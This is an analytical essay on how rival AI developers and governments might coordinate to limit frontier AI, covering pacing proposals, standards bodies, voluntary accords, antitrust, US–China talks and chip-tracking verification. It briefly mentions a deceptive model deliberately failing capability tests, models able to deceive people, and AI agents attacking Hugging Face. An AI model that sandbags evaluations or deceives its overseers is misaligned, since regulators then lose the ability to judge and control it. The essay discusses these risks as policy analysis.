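**Verification.** Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, so OpenAI's 2023 proposal to track computing power and energy use is a plausible start. But the chips that train models also run them for customers, and an inspector might not be able to tell which a busy data centre was doing. Better methods could also let a secret project get the same result with fewer chips. A country that let inspectors into its data centres would face the Soviet Union's problem, because the visits could help its rivals steal from the centres or sabotage them.

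If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google merged without a legal ban on others, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would continue. New competitors would appear too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI to start another company in 2024. If the merged project paused for a year, it would give up the West's lead over China, which averages seven months.

Only governments could impose the ban. Forethought's plan would give countries that stopped frontier training cheap access to AI and a share of the profits, and would cut other countries off from AI-related trade. This could work on a country that has no leading developer to protect. It is much less likely to work on China, which has its own models and a large home market.

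Governments would also have to permit the merger, and even limited cooperation arouses suspicion. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had worked with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that the companies' concerns about antitrust law made many people suspect ulterior motives.

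The leading developer might join a merger if it made disaster less likely and gave the leader a large enough share. Suppose three companies have a 60%, 20% and 20% chance of winning a race that has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and a merger would cut the chance of disaster to 10%. Each company values winning at 1, and losing or a disaster at 0. The leader's expected value from racing is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, so it would accept any share of the merged project above 0.48/0.9, or about 53%. Each of the others would accept anything above about 18%. These minimum shares add up to about 89%, so a deal is possible.

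As with Fearon's two states, overconfidence could prevent a deal. If each company believed it had a 50% chance of winning, their demands would total 133%. Like the American officials of 1946, companies may refuse to share because they overestimate their lead. Close competition should make a fair division easier to find, but only if each company admits that it could easily lose.

Allied countries can offer the United States more than they could in the days of Intelsat. ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan are currently irreplaceable in making advanced chips, so the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could offer secure supplies or threaten to withhold them. The allies could also share the cost and let their best researchers take part.

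China would be much harder to include. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group because it assumes that the United States would object, and leaves Taiwan out to make it easier for China to join later. If China did join, the United States, its main rival, would make most of the project's decisions. China would also have to stop its own frontier training, while other countries kept control of the data centres and the divided model. The new talks between the US and Chinese governments are far from such an agreement.

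A merger is most likely among American companies, perhaps with allied governments. It would probably require a serious AI disaster or a direct order from the US government. A merger could end the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, but the race between the United States and China would continue, with fewer independent developers on the American side.

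## Could rivals agree on common limits and stay separate?

Common limits would require less of AI companies than a merger, which would end their independence. Each company would keep its own owners, staff and products, but all would accept the same rules, which could ban certain systems or set conditions for building them. Airlines already compete under common limits. None of them may carry passengers in an aircraft that regulators have not certified.

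### When restraint is stable

Suppose two developers agree not to train an AI above a certain level until they know how to make it safe. Each can keep the limit or secretly break it. In this table, the first number is the value of the result to developer A and the second is its value to developer B:

| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A breaks the limit | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

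Both would rather keep the limit together than race. But if B keeps it, A gets 8 by breaking it instead of 6, and if B breaks it, A gets 2 by breaking it too instead of 0. Since B faces the same choice, both break the limit and get 2 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspection can change the result. Suppose inspectors discover a violation with probability q, early enough for the other developer to resume its own work, so that both end up with 2. Breaking the limit while the other developer keeps it is then worth 8(1 − q) + 2q, or 8 − 6q, on average. This is less than 6 if q is more than one third. With a 50% chance of discovery, the table becomes:

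| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| A breaks the limit | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither developer now gains by being the only one to cheat. But a race is also stable, because a developer that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too (2 instead of 1). So each also needs a reason to expect the other to comply. A fine of 4 for every violation that inspectors discover would provide that reason, because complying would then be the better choice whatever the other developer did.

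Inspectors have to catch cheating more reliably when it brings a bigger prize. If a secret violation could bring lasting dominance worth 20 instead of 8, inspectors would have to catch it at least 78% of the time to deter it without a fine. Limits are therefore easier to keep while a violation would bring only a modest advantage, which is a reason to agree on them early.

The leading companies are still in a situation close to the one shown in the first table. In November 2026, OpenAI complained that it increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

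### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

"Pacing" means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Employees of AI companies supported the idea in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which binds nobody. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have.
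2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can learn more from them. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

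The evaluators are meant to let rivals trust one another. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Anthropic committed to this step and OpenAI followed. But Mowshowitz writes that neither has given evaluators everything an employee could see, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

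Amodei compares the evaluators to government supervisors who work inside large banks. Even supervisors with legal powers can fail. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five parts, which would apply only to frontier companies:

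- Developers would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable new model could not help to develop its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
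- Developers could not train or use models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the second and fifth parts together come close to a licence to train. A government agency could stop a company from training a model even without immediate danger. Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies use for research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making their models safer. He has not said where the thresholds should be, which is the hardest part of the law to write.

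*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would apply even if developers learn to align it perfectly, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. They could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI also wants "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed". Parekh notes that OpenAI's paper, unlike Amodei, does not mention a role for government, a waiting period or any means of enforcement.

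OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Testers calculate it from the probability the model gave to each word, or part of a word, that came next in a text. For N probabilities, p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

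Perplexity is easy to measure, but the result depends on the text, and a developer could improve its score by training on the test. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous. This is a good reason to combine perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI proposes.

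### A standards body paid for by the industry

The body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026 would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, AI companies would fund it, the US government would back it, and independent members would hold a majority on its board. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, a model would later have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

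OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Two weeks later, Stan gave the body's reported name and wrote that the companies had first wanted federal oversight (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

FINRA is funded by the industry, but its power comes from the law. A firm that sells securities to the American public must generally belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel it. A company expelled from a voluntary AI authority could keep selling its models. Amodei has therefore argued for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

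Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A standards body would have to examine models before the developer's employees started using them, as Amodei's proposed law would require.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system.

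*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It does not create a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company could choose a much easier audit than another. The signatories agreed to meet and develop shared standards, and they acknowledged in the text that it may later make sense to turn the promises into law. But the accord does not limit capability, so a company could keep every promise in it and still train new models as fast as it can.

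In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the companies' voluntary commitments as a path towards self-regulation but thinks they leave important questions open. Amodei does not think self-regulation can be enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

Trump also told government departments to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and in October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean ordinary AI in official American documents.

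### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Members of Congress disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In October Anthropic's lobbyists promoted an industry draft that would also have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of LawAI says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that this draft would have let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. A later essay by Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls for broader government powers and would leave states free to set stricter rules in most areas.

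The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive regulations.

Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, and Parekh expects Senate Democrats to introduce a comprehensive AI bill. It would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

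Some binding rules already exist at state level. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit what they can train. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California applies the law will influence AI policy elsewhere. Mowshowitz warns that companies can comply with such laws in form only. Anthropic, for example, wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy.

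### Could an agreement break antitrust law?

Rival companies that agree to slow down could be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and simple agreements to restrict output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

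The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could regard a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. A promise to slow down together is legally far riskier than a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection.

Safety is not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In the 1970s a society of American engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. An AI company might also fail to persuade a court that competition itself was dangerous.

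Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a private pact but a much smaller one to government regulation. If Congress set the limits, each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. Competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for such a law. The government can also approve an agreement between companies. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment with some protection from antitrust claims.

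### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

Common rules could also help the companies that write them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier developers would let the big laboratories shut out newcomers, because only the big laboratories can afford large legal teams. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

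Hassabis and Amodei would both exempt smaller companies. The exemption would protect a start-up only until it could compete at the frontier, when established companies have the most reason to want it to fail. Regulators could reduce the risk of the rules being used to keep it out by publishing the tests, charging fees in proportion to revenue and letting applicants appeal to a court. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

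Open-weight developers have more reason to worry. Hassabis would apply the same tests to open and closed models. But a company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer that has published a model's parameters can do neither, so it would have to prove in advance that the model was safe even after strangers had altered it. That might exclude the most capable open-weight models. Whether this is unfair depends on how dangerous those models are, because everyone else is also at risk if the developer can't recall a model.

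Meta and Nvidia have accepted the mildest rules. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called the White House accord "a significant positive step". But OpenAI's announcement in September named only Anthropic and Google as its partners in the standards body. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI, Parekh writes. Nvidia sells the chips that train most leading models, so a limit on computing power would directly reduce its sales, while capability thresholds would affect them only indirectly, if at all.

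### What if outsiders keep going?

A limit that binds only some developers gives the others a chance to catch up. Amodei wants to combine rules at home with measures that slow China down. He wants Congress to pass the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which would strengthen controls on chips and chip-making equipment. He would also stop Chinese developers from using foreign data centres remotely and crack down on "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)).

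This is difficult by Amodei's own numbers. If every 60- to 90-day wait delayed progress by its full length, gaining the extra year he hopes for would take about four to six generations of models. But he says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the delay could use up their entire lead unless Chinese progress slowed as well.

Chinese AI progress might slow somewhat if American progress does. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, they will have less to copy. Export controls would also leave them with fewer chips. But the controls give China a reason to reject cooperation. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The United States may find it hard to hold China back while asking it to join a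 common limit.

### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in late September to talks that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the two governments had not yet said when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information they would share.

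By 11 November the US and China had launched the dialogue but were still establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. These steps would not limit what either country can build.

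Even a simple warning channel needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and employ technical staff to handle the warnings. A likely incident would be an AI agent from one country breaking into websites in the other.

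Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, thinks the summit may have achieved nearly as much as the relationship currently allows. The United States is clearly ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. As in 1946, neither the leader nor the follower has much reason to accept a freeze.

The Cold War gives some reason to be patient with rivals that are slow to agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and less than two months later signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when each had many more than in 1963.

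### What atomic inspectors can and cannot do

An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Altman reportedly favours, could provide some of the verification that two rival states would need. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for tiny particles that could reveal secret enrichment. They try to notice quickly if roughly enough material for one bomb goes missing, which is about 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235.

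The IAEA cannot force a country to stop developing nuclear weapons. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, where a veto can block any response. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The IAEA also has little control over the countries that were ahead when the treaty began. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer, and the IAEA does not limit their arsenals. An AI agency that exempted the leaders in the same way would not cover the United States and China, the two countries whose AI matters most. Altman's agency would also audit AI systems before release, but the IAEA does not approve reactors before they start. To control frontier AI, a new agency would need powers that the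 strongest countries have never given the IAEA.

### Can inspectors track chips as they track uranium?

Advanced AI chips resemble enriched uranium in some useful ways. They are hard to make, and training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them. Inspectors could keep a register of the chips and visit the buildings that house them. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to include a way to confirm their location.

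A chip's location does not reveal what it is being used for. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors could repeat small parts of the run to check the record. They would only need to examine a sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 10,000 of a country's million registered chips, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000.

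That calculation assumes the register is complete. Companies have already sold millions of advanced chips without any such register, and smugglers have moved some of them across borders. A secret uranium plant can leave particles that inspectors later find, but a chip that has finished a secret training run leaves no comparable trace outside the building. Inspectors also have to act before the run ends, because the model's owner can then copy it elsewhere.

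A limit on what inspectors can count may also shift the competition to things they cannot count. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had, which satellites could see. Both then put more warheads on each missile. If governments limited chips, developers would put more effort into algorithms that need fewer of them, and governments would have to tighten the limit every few years to keep the same effect.

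Monitoring could still work reasonably well for the largest training runs over the next few years. In the pay-off table, a 50% chance of discovery kept mutual restraint stable when cheating brought a modest advantage, but it would not do so if one secret run could bring lasting dominance.

### Would a ban be better?

Some critics think pacing would let the most dangerous work continue. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than it is today. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot judge models one at a time, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do. They fear companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports.

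This criticism applies most strongly to capability thresholds, which depend on tests that a deceptive model might deliberately fail. A ban on training beyond a fixed amount would be easier to apply, because inspectors would not have to decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough. But it would need the same monitoring of chips, and the temptation to cheat would grow if the forbidden AI seemed likely to give its owner dominance.

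Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. Only the first reason would no longer apply if every country joined a pause. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. The Sanders–Casar bill would bind companies in the United States but could not by itself bind China.

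### What rivals have agreed so far

By early December 2026 the main efforts had reached these stages:

| Measure | Stage | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Begun, with incomplete access | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies | Voluntary |
| SB 53 in California | In force | Binding, but no limit on capability |
| US–China dialogue | Begun | No binding limits |
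| US–China incident channel | Being set up in November | No binding limits |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned | None yet |
| Waiting period and capability thresholds | Proposed | None yet |
| Ban on superintelligence | Bill in Congress | None yet |

Companies and governments have agreed to share some information and follow some procedures. None of the measures in force requires a developer to give up a lead, as a real limit sometimes would.

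A common limit inside the United States is the most realistic next step. The leading companies have asked for shared standards, Congress can solve the antitrust problem, and an American agency could inspect their data centres without a treaty. The clearest sign of progress would be a law allowing that agency to stop a training run.

An international limit is much further away, because the United States and China would have to accept inspections that neither has publicly offered. If they have not yet agreed on which accidents to report, they are unlikely to agree soon on a joint project or a single AI with authority over both.
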